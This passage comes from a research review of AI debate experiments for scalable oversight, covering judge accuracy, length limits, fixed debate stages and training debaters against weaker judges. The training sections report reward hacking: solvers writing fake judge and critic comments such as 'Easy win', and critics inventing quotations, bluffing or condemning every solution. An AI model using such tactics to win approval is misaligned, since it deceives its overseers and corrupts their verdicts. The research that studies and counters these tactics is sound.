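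In the three successful pairs, the judge's rate of approving wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points while its rate of rejecting correct ones stayed roughly the same, so discrimination rose by about as much. Templates are meant to produce this result. But the models were arguing for solutions they had produced themselves, so the critic was mostly catching honest mistakes. The finding about verification also suggests that very weak judges may be unable to check an objection even when it is correct and clearly stated.

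### Judges who start with an opinion

Stories and puzzles are convenient for debate experiments because few judges care about the answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead chose factual claims about COVID-19 and recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics as judges. GPT-4o argued from reference sources, and the judges could ask questions between rounds.

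Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The published breakdown implies that people accepted the consultant's answer about 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a gap of 21 points. With debate, the gap was 40 points.

Much of the benefit of debate came from protecting people who started with the right answer. When a consultant wrongly contradicted them, half changed their minds. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics. The advantage for sceptics was not statistically significant, although they did become more accurate after debates.

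Carro and colleagues used less familiar scientific subjects, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, and two copies of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, as debaters. Both debaters and consultants had to keep to one coherent line of reasoning. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy made people more confident, but their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

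An accuracy of 57.6% is still a discrimination of only 15 points. The debate group also started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise may have been a return towards chance. Another group's results are some evidence against that explanation. This group read debates before discussing them with each other, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, although the change was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

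People who were less confident beforehand seemed to gain slightly more from debate, though the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, an opponent would be most useful where a lone AI is most dangerous, since Jones and colleagues found that a lone AI was no more persuasive to unsure students when it argued for the truth. High confidence was also poor protection, because 45% of the answers their students gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

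Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the facts were probably in the larger models' training data, so a debate could add little and might persuade them to change a right answer. Rahman and colleagues had found AI judges about as accurate as people, and more accurate when the models played human characters with particular backgrounds and beliefs. Developers evidently have to test the AI judge they plan to use, because good results with human judges don't carry over.

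### Limits on length

Nearly all of these protocols limit how much a debater can write. Michael and colleagues allowed 750 characters per turn, Khan and colleagues 150 words, and Carro and colleagues 100 words. Carro and colleagues set their limit to keep people's attention, while Khan and colleagues wanted to stop AI judges from favouring whoever wrote more. Consultants in the first two experiments got twice the space per turn, so that the judge read about as much as in a debate.

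That makes the comparison between debate and consultancy fairer, but the comparison then can't show what the limit itself contributed. A limit stops one side from winning by volume. It may also stop an honest debater from explaining a long chain of reasoning, which was the difficulty Barnes and Christiano had with physics questions. This harm may outweigh the benefit for untrained models, but the benefit may be larger for models in training, because they can learn that longer arguments win.

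Michael and colleagues also gave the judge a reason to keep debates short. A judge's score was

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

A judge who gave the right answer a probability of 50% scored −1, and one who gave it 80% scored about −0.32. Another round was therefore worth the penalty if it was likely to make the judge even slightly better informed. Judges still stopped too soon. In a third of their mistakes, they had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so the debaters had no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning.

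### Fixed stages and a facts-only rule

The debates that most resemble a template are in Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They come from four short detective stories, about a missing necklace, briefcase, school trophy and football player. One AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The readers who judged the debates never saw the stories. Each debate had three stages, and side A spoke first in all of them:

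1. Each side described the case, choosing facts that favoured it but not yet interpreting them.
2. Each side accused its suspect.
3. Each side rejected the other's accusation, without bringing in new evidence.

The rules prescribed what individual sentences had to do. In an ordinary accusation, one sentence stated who was guilty, the next gave the facts, and the third explained why those facts pointed to guilt. These are close to Toulmin's claim, grounds and warrant. Debaters could interpret the facts of the story as they liked, but they could not invent facts or bring in outside evidence.

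Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways, leaving the other side's words unchanged. The manipulated side kept returning to its opening point, relied on a fallacy, used technical jargon or made its argument longer. Each story had one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones, for 68 debates in total. Half of the manipulated debates favoured the culprit's accuser and half favoured the other side.

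Before showing manipulated debates to readers, Liu and colleagues had six AI models judge each one and its plain version. They kept a manipulation only if at least one model switched towards the manipulated side and none switched away, and otherwise generated a new one. The results are therefore closer to what an arguer could achieve by trying out drafts on AI models before showing one to a person. They don't show what jargon or length does on average.

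After exclusions, 369 people had each judged one debate:

| Debate | Readers who chose side A |
|---|---|
| Neither side manipulated | 70.8% |
| Side A manipulated | 66.9% |
| Side B manipulated | 49.7% |

Moving the manipulation from side B to side A raised side A's share by 17.2 points. Liu and colleagues report half of this gap, 8.6 points, as the average shift towards the manipulated side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Side A did slightly worse with a manipulation than in the plain debates, which had no manipulation, so all of the apparent benefit over plain argument went to side B. Only 72 people read a plain debate, so this may be noise.

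None of the four manipulations had a statistically significant effect by itself. The estimated effects ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. Each estimate was based on 72 to 76 readers, compared with 297 for all four together, so the margin of error was about 11 points rather than about 6, which is larger than nearly all of the estimates. The differences between the four were also far too small to show which had the largest effect.

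The longer arguments contained a second relevant reason with its own supporting facts, so readers who shifted towards their conclusions may have been responding to evidence rather than to length. Jargon and fallacies are better examples of gaming because they added no information about who was guilty.

A facts-only rule evidently doesn't prevent this kind of persuasion, because a debater can obey it and still reason badly or use forensic language to make an ordinary clue sound significant. But the experiment had no free-form condition, so it can't show whether the stages made readers more or less vulnerable. Liu and colleagues also instructed the debaters to use these tactics and did not test whether models would learn them.

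Readers were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that side spoke second, so overall they did little better than chance. This gap is larger than the effect of the manipulations, but speaking order may not explain all of it. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, and one pair of stories may have been harder. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write at the same time because earlier research had found that judges favoured the second speaker. Since the direction of the bias seems to vary, the safest rule is probably to judge every debate twice, with the order reversed the second time, as Khan and colleagues did with AI judges.

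There is little evidence that later stages help either. Counterarguments made no difference in Parrish and colleagues' two-turn experiment. Elasky and colleagues found that, in the pairs of models that benefited from a critic, removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts the same. Nearly all the benefit came from one independent criticism, which also takes less computation than an exchange with rebuttals. Rebuttals might still matter with debaters who have learned to make false criticisms.

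### What the judge is told to do

Instructions to the judge can matter as much as rules for the debaters. When Elasky and colleagues reran one successful pair with a simpler judge prompt, the critic's benefit fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Debate scores barely changed, but the judge working without a critic did better than it had under the original prompt. A developer who tested only the original prompt would have credited the critic with fixing a problem partly caused by the prompt's wording.

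The rules can also let the judge decline to decide. In their two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues first made it worthwhile for judges to answer when they were at least 60% sure, then raised the threshold to 75%. Among judges who had read both rounds of argument, wrong answers fell from 20.7% to 13.3% of the total, but right answers also fell, from 72.2% to 64.7%. The higher threshold is better only if accepting a false claim does more harm than leaving a true one undecided. In Carro and colleagues' data, keeping only the verdicts that people gave with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0% but discarded nearly three-quarters of the verdicts.

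Several judges can also vote. Majority votes among Carro and colleagues' human judges were correct 43.1% of the time before debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before voting did not improve accuracy. On panels made of copies of one AI model, requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The loss came mainly from panels in which most judges were told to hold a correct general belief about the subject. Accuracy on those panels fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Discussion helped only when the panel mixed different models and characters.

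Telling judges to watch for rhetorical tricks looks less promising. Liu and colleagues' readers reported noticing bias in 55% of the manipulated debates, but also in 49% of the plain ones. Readers who correctly identified the side using the tricks chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. They were still no better at finding the culprit, because the side using the tricks was sometimes right.

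Directing judges to a particular kind of evidence might work better. Readers who cited physical evidence for their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited things like motive or opportunity. But the readers chose their own reasons, and physical clues may have been more telling in some stories than in others, so someone would have to test the instruction before relying on it.

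## Whether the rules hold when models are trained to win

A rule about the form of arguments can help a judge at first and stop helping once a model trains against that judge. Suppose 70% of an untrained system's working patches come with a specific mechanism, compared with 30% of its faulty ones. A judge who accepts only patches with a specific mechanism then has a discrimination of 40 points. But training makes whatever the judge accepts more common. If it is easier to learn to write specific-sounding mechanisms than to program better, nearly every patch will soon have one, and the judge's discrimination will fall close to zero.

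In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found an early sign that the effect of training a model to win depends on whether it has an opponent. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to argue about short stories that the judge could see only through quotations. The model wrote pairs of speeches for the same side, and training made it more likely to write the kind the judge found convincing. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points when the model trained as a debater, but showed no clear change when it trained as a consultant, with no opponent.

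Debaters and consultants could both quote the story. By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words than at the start, while consultants quoted 70% fewer, though the consultants' change was barely significant. In the consultants' second speeches, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in their first. The consultants also seem to have learned tricks that suited one particular judge. When Arnesen and colleagues tried a second judge model, the two judges' verdicts on successive versions of the debater had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultant.

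Rebuttals added little to the judge's accuracy, which was 77% in debates and 75% when it read speeches from two consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments.

### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a much more capable model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Their judge, Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout. Each round of debate training worked like this:

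1. The model, as solver, reasons privately and then writes a solution for the judge.
2. The same model, with different instructions, acts as a critic and responds to the solution.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. If six votes go to the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

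For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained a solver with the same judge but no critic. They also trained another on the true answers, to see roughly how much the model could learn from perfect feedback. In the other runs, they used the true answers only for measurement.

They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts and FN the number of correct answers it rejects, then

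MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and one who is always wrong scores −1. When a judge does better than chance, the coefficient is the geometric mean of discrimination and a second difference, namely the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of rejected answers that are correct.

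Suppose a judge accepts 80 of 100 correct answers and 40 of 100 wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.41. After some training, the judge accepts 95 of the correct answers and 85 of the wrong ones. It now accepts 90% of all answers instead of 60%, so the solver's reward has increased, but the MCC has fallen to 0.17. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of hacking. The MCC also falls if a critic learns to get correct answers rejected.

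### What the solver learned without an opponent

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC steadily fell. The solver's accuracy on problems outside the training set rose to 72.6% and then declined. A developer without the true answers would have seen only the rising reward, and wouldn't have known when to stop training.

The solver learned to use authoritative language, skip steps and declare problems flawed. It also learned to write comments as if it were the judge or the critic, which it did in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

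In one problem, a secretary always types the top letter on a pile. The boss delivers nine letters during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed the eighth. The question was how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The right answer is 704. The solver answered 128 because it assumed that the ninth letter always comes next, but the secretary might have typed that letter before lunch, or the boss might deliver it later in the afternoon. After its mistake, the solver wrote imaginary comments from the critic and the judge, including "Logic is clean" and "Easy win," and the real judge accepted the answer.

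These tricks also seem to carry over well to new problems. The gap in reward between training problems and unseen ones was much smaller for solvers trained with the judge than for the one trained on true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's flaws are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. This could be a serious problem for argument templates, because a system that discovers a harmless-sounding weakness that the judge never penalizes could use it in arguments about patches, drugs and legal cases.

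### The numbered-steps experiment

Kenton and colleagues also tried to make solutions easier to check without a critic. They instructed the solver to write its visible solution in numbered steps, each under a character limit, and deducted reward when it broke the format. They hoped the judge could then evaluate the solution one short, easy step at a time. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to training a model under a mandatory argument template.

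With the required format, accuracy improved more slowly at first than with free prose, peaked at a lower level and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues speculate that keeping to the format diverted some of the model's capacity from the mathematics, but they didn't analyse the solutions in detail.

Their explanation fits the lower peak better than the faster decline. The format applied only to the visible solution, so the solver could reason privately without numbered steps. The character limit may also have led the solver to omit justifications that a judge needs to catch a bad step, while the numbering still made the solution look orderly. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

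The template requires a mechanism, a precedent and a weakest link, which the arguer might prefer to leave out, while numbering the steps only divides up what the solution already contains. A solver that had to name its least certain step might have directed the judge to the mistake about the ninth letter. The template also doesn't limit length, so an arguer could explain a difficult step in full.

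But mathematics should have been a favourable subject for a format like this. A judge can check a step in a calculation using only what is on the page, whereas checking a precedent means looking outside the argument. A program can also enforce numbering and character limits exactly, but it can't enforce a requirement to admit the most serious weakness. If an easily enforced format made hacking worse on problems the judge could often solve, one that is harder to enforce probably won't prevent hacking by itself.

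Side-by-side comparison, another reasonable idea, failed in a preliminary test. Kim and Khashabi had found that AI judges were best at telling right answers from wrong ones when they saw two arguments together. But when Kenton and colleagues showed their judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred, the solver hacked the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. The judge's preferences were based on things other than correctness, and training amplified them.

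### A critic with a word limit

Adding a critic worked better. The judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of declining. The peak was also slightly higher:

| How the solver trained | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on true answers, a gain of only 2 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important. Slower training might partly explain why the accuracy lasted, because they cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and spent only half of each batch on solutions. But slower training alone wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak.

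The improvement depended on limiting the critiques the judge saw to 50, 100 or 150 words. The critic could still reason privately at length, but it lost reward in proportion to how far its critique exceeded the limit. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer critiques. In a separate account of the work, Kenton and colleagues add that the solver's accuracy collapsed in those runs.

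A rule about form can therefore still work after training. The word limit probably worked because it kept critics from exploiting one known weakness of the judge, and because a program could enforce it without judging the critique's content. A limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle error, but in one debate 100 words were enough. The critic pointed out that the solver had based its answer on a boundary value that the variables could never reach, and the judge correctly rejected the solution.

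Rules that were only instructions held up less well. Some critics were told to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions, while others were told to make the strongest case against the solver. After training, both kinds objected to good and bad solutions alike, because the reward was the same for both. Training also overrode instructions in ways that helped the developer. Solvers told to give wrong answers learned to ignore that instruction, since correct answers won more votes. A template that only told an arguer to choose its weakest link honestly would probably have as little effect, unless the reward also depended on an honest choice.

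The second set of instructions included something close to having an opponent name the weakest link. A critic that couldn't find a mistake had to tell the judge which part of the solution deserved the most attention. In one sample debate about a correct solution, the critic picked out a routine piece of calculus. The solver replied that the calculation was standard, and the judge accepted the solution. An opponent who must always name something will sometimes name a step that has no error, so the judge still has to check the step.

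A critic also needs more than the true answer to persuade a judge. In another test, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train critics for two tasks. Critics trained to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, but those trained to persuade the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or because its verdict rarely changed.

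### When the judge can't do the mathematics

Flash Lite could solve many of the problems on its own, which may have limited how much the critic could mislead it. Kenton and colleagues therefore weakened it by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words.

The critic then relied mainly on bluffing. It routinely invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the solver had misread the question, and it used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The judge was easily swayed. Software could catch the invented quotations by checking them against the solution, which is in the transcript, but it could not catch a false claim about what the question means.

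Letting the solver rebut the critic made the weakened judge's MCC more stable than with a critic alone, and the solver became nearly as accurate as one trained with the ordinary judge and a critic. However, the solver also learned to use capitals and accuse the critic in its rebuttals. With the ordinary judge, a rebuttal made no difference. Elasky and colleagues had likewise found that rebuttals helped little with untrained models, though *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online post about that work, cautions that they might still matter in training.

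The judge did worse in another team's training experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model solved easier mathematics problems, and a much smaller Llama model was the judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then called it wrong in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

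Even so, the solver's accuracy kept improving. This can happen because the solver needs only a slightly better chance of winning when it is right. If a hostile judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution is still more likely to win, though by only 15 percentage points. The results came from a single set of runs, so they illustrate the problem but are weaker evidence of how common it is. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and suggest that this is why the other team artificially restricted the model's private reasoning.

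Whether a dishonest critic matters depends on what the debate is for. Kenton and colleagues intend to keep only the solver's first answer after training, so they mostly don't mind if the critic lies, as long as the solver improves. But an engineer who has to decide whether to install a patch gets little from the debate if the critic has learned to attack every patch and the judge has learned nothing.

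### Selecting drafts instead of training

Training runs are expensive, so researchers sometimes approximate them with best-of-N selection. The model writes N drafts, the judge scores each one, and only the highest-scoring draft counts. A larger N means more optimisation pressure, although the model does not change.

Selection can do a lot of damage if the judge's favourite drafts are wrong. Suppose that 60 of a system's 100 possible drafts are correct, but that the five the judge likes best are all wrong. A single random draft comes from those five only 5% of the time. With 20 random drafts, the chance that at least one comes from the top five is

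1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The judge will pick that draft whenever it appears. If the judge's scores for the other 95 drafts are unrelated to correctness, accuracy falls from 60% with one draft to about 23% when the judge picks the highest-scoring of 20.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used this method to test debate on 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker Qwen model estimated the probability that each solution was correct. Arcadia Alignment could then vary how strongly it selected solutions, critiques and rebuttals without generating new ones.

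When the judge saw only the solutions, stronger selection made the programs more likely to win approval but less likely to be correct. On the visual puzzles, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 points, so the same judge can be safe to optimise against on one task and unsafe on another. Adding a critic removed the harmful effect on programs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programs and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Giving the solver more room to think worked better than debate on the proofs, but not on the other two tasks.

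Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference overall compared with using ordinary ones. It did help on five of the ten programming problems, mainly because the selected critiques found a specific input for which the program gave the wrong answer. In one example, the judge gave a faulty program a 59% chance of being correct after a critique that failed to find such an input, and a chance of about zero after one that succeeded. This suggests that, at least in programming, requiring critics to supply a runnable test that the program fails would be more useful than requiring them to name a weak point.

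Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion about whether the critic has to improve alongside the solver. In their preliminary runs, critics that didn't train with the solver gave results similar to or worse than using no critic. Both findings could be right. A solver in training can learn a trick on one problem and reuse it on the next, which best-of-N selection doesn't allow because it treats each question separately. An unchanging critic might be good enough until the solver learns what the critic misses. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that stronger critics may become useful only after selection begins to exploit the ordinary ones, and most of its tests didn't reach that point.

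### Small models that learned very little

Guan and Hou tried training models on questions about long passages to follow the prover-estimator protocol, which is meant to deal with obfuscated arguments. They rewarded the estimator for accurate probabilities using the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the truth (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and an estimator that always outputs 50% gets 0.25.

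Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% with no clear upward trend, and its Brier scores varied widely. The prover behaved much like the original model, and its average reward stayed near or below zero. In a sample debate from a trained model, the prover's subclaims were largely unrelated to each other, and the estimator rated all of them close to 50%.

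Guan and Hou attribute the models' failure to improve to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how models learn. Their measurements show little sign of the exploitation they report and seem to fit a simpler explanation, that the models were too small and trained too briefly. Most of the work used a model with 1 billion parameters, and its prover was updated at most 20 times. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also failed to improve, but even these are small, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds. The debates were too shallow to contain a well-hidden flaw, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether the protocol prevents obfuscation.

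One of their proposals for future work closely resembles an argument template. They would replace the prover's free-form subclaims with a few fixed types, such as quoting evidence or pointing out a contradiction, each "with required fields", and compare how well the models learn with and without this structure. The required fields might help by keeping a weak model's subclaims relevant enough for the estimator to learn from them. A capable model doesn't need that help, and a test of one would have to run long enough to show whether it learns to fill in the fields without making its claims any truer.
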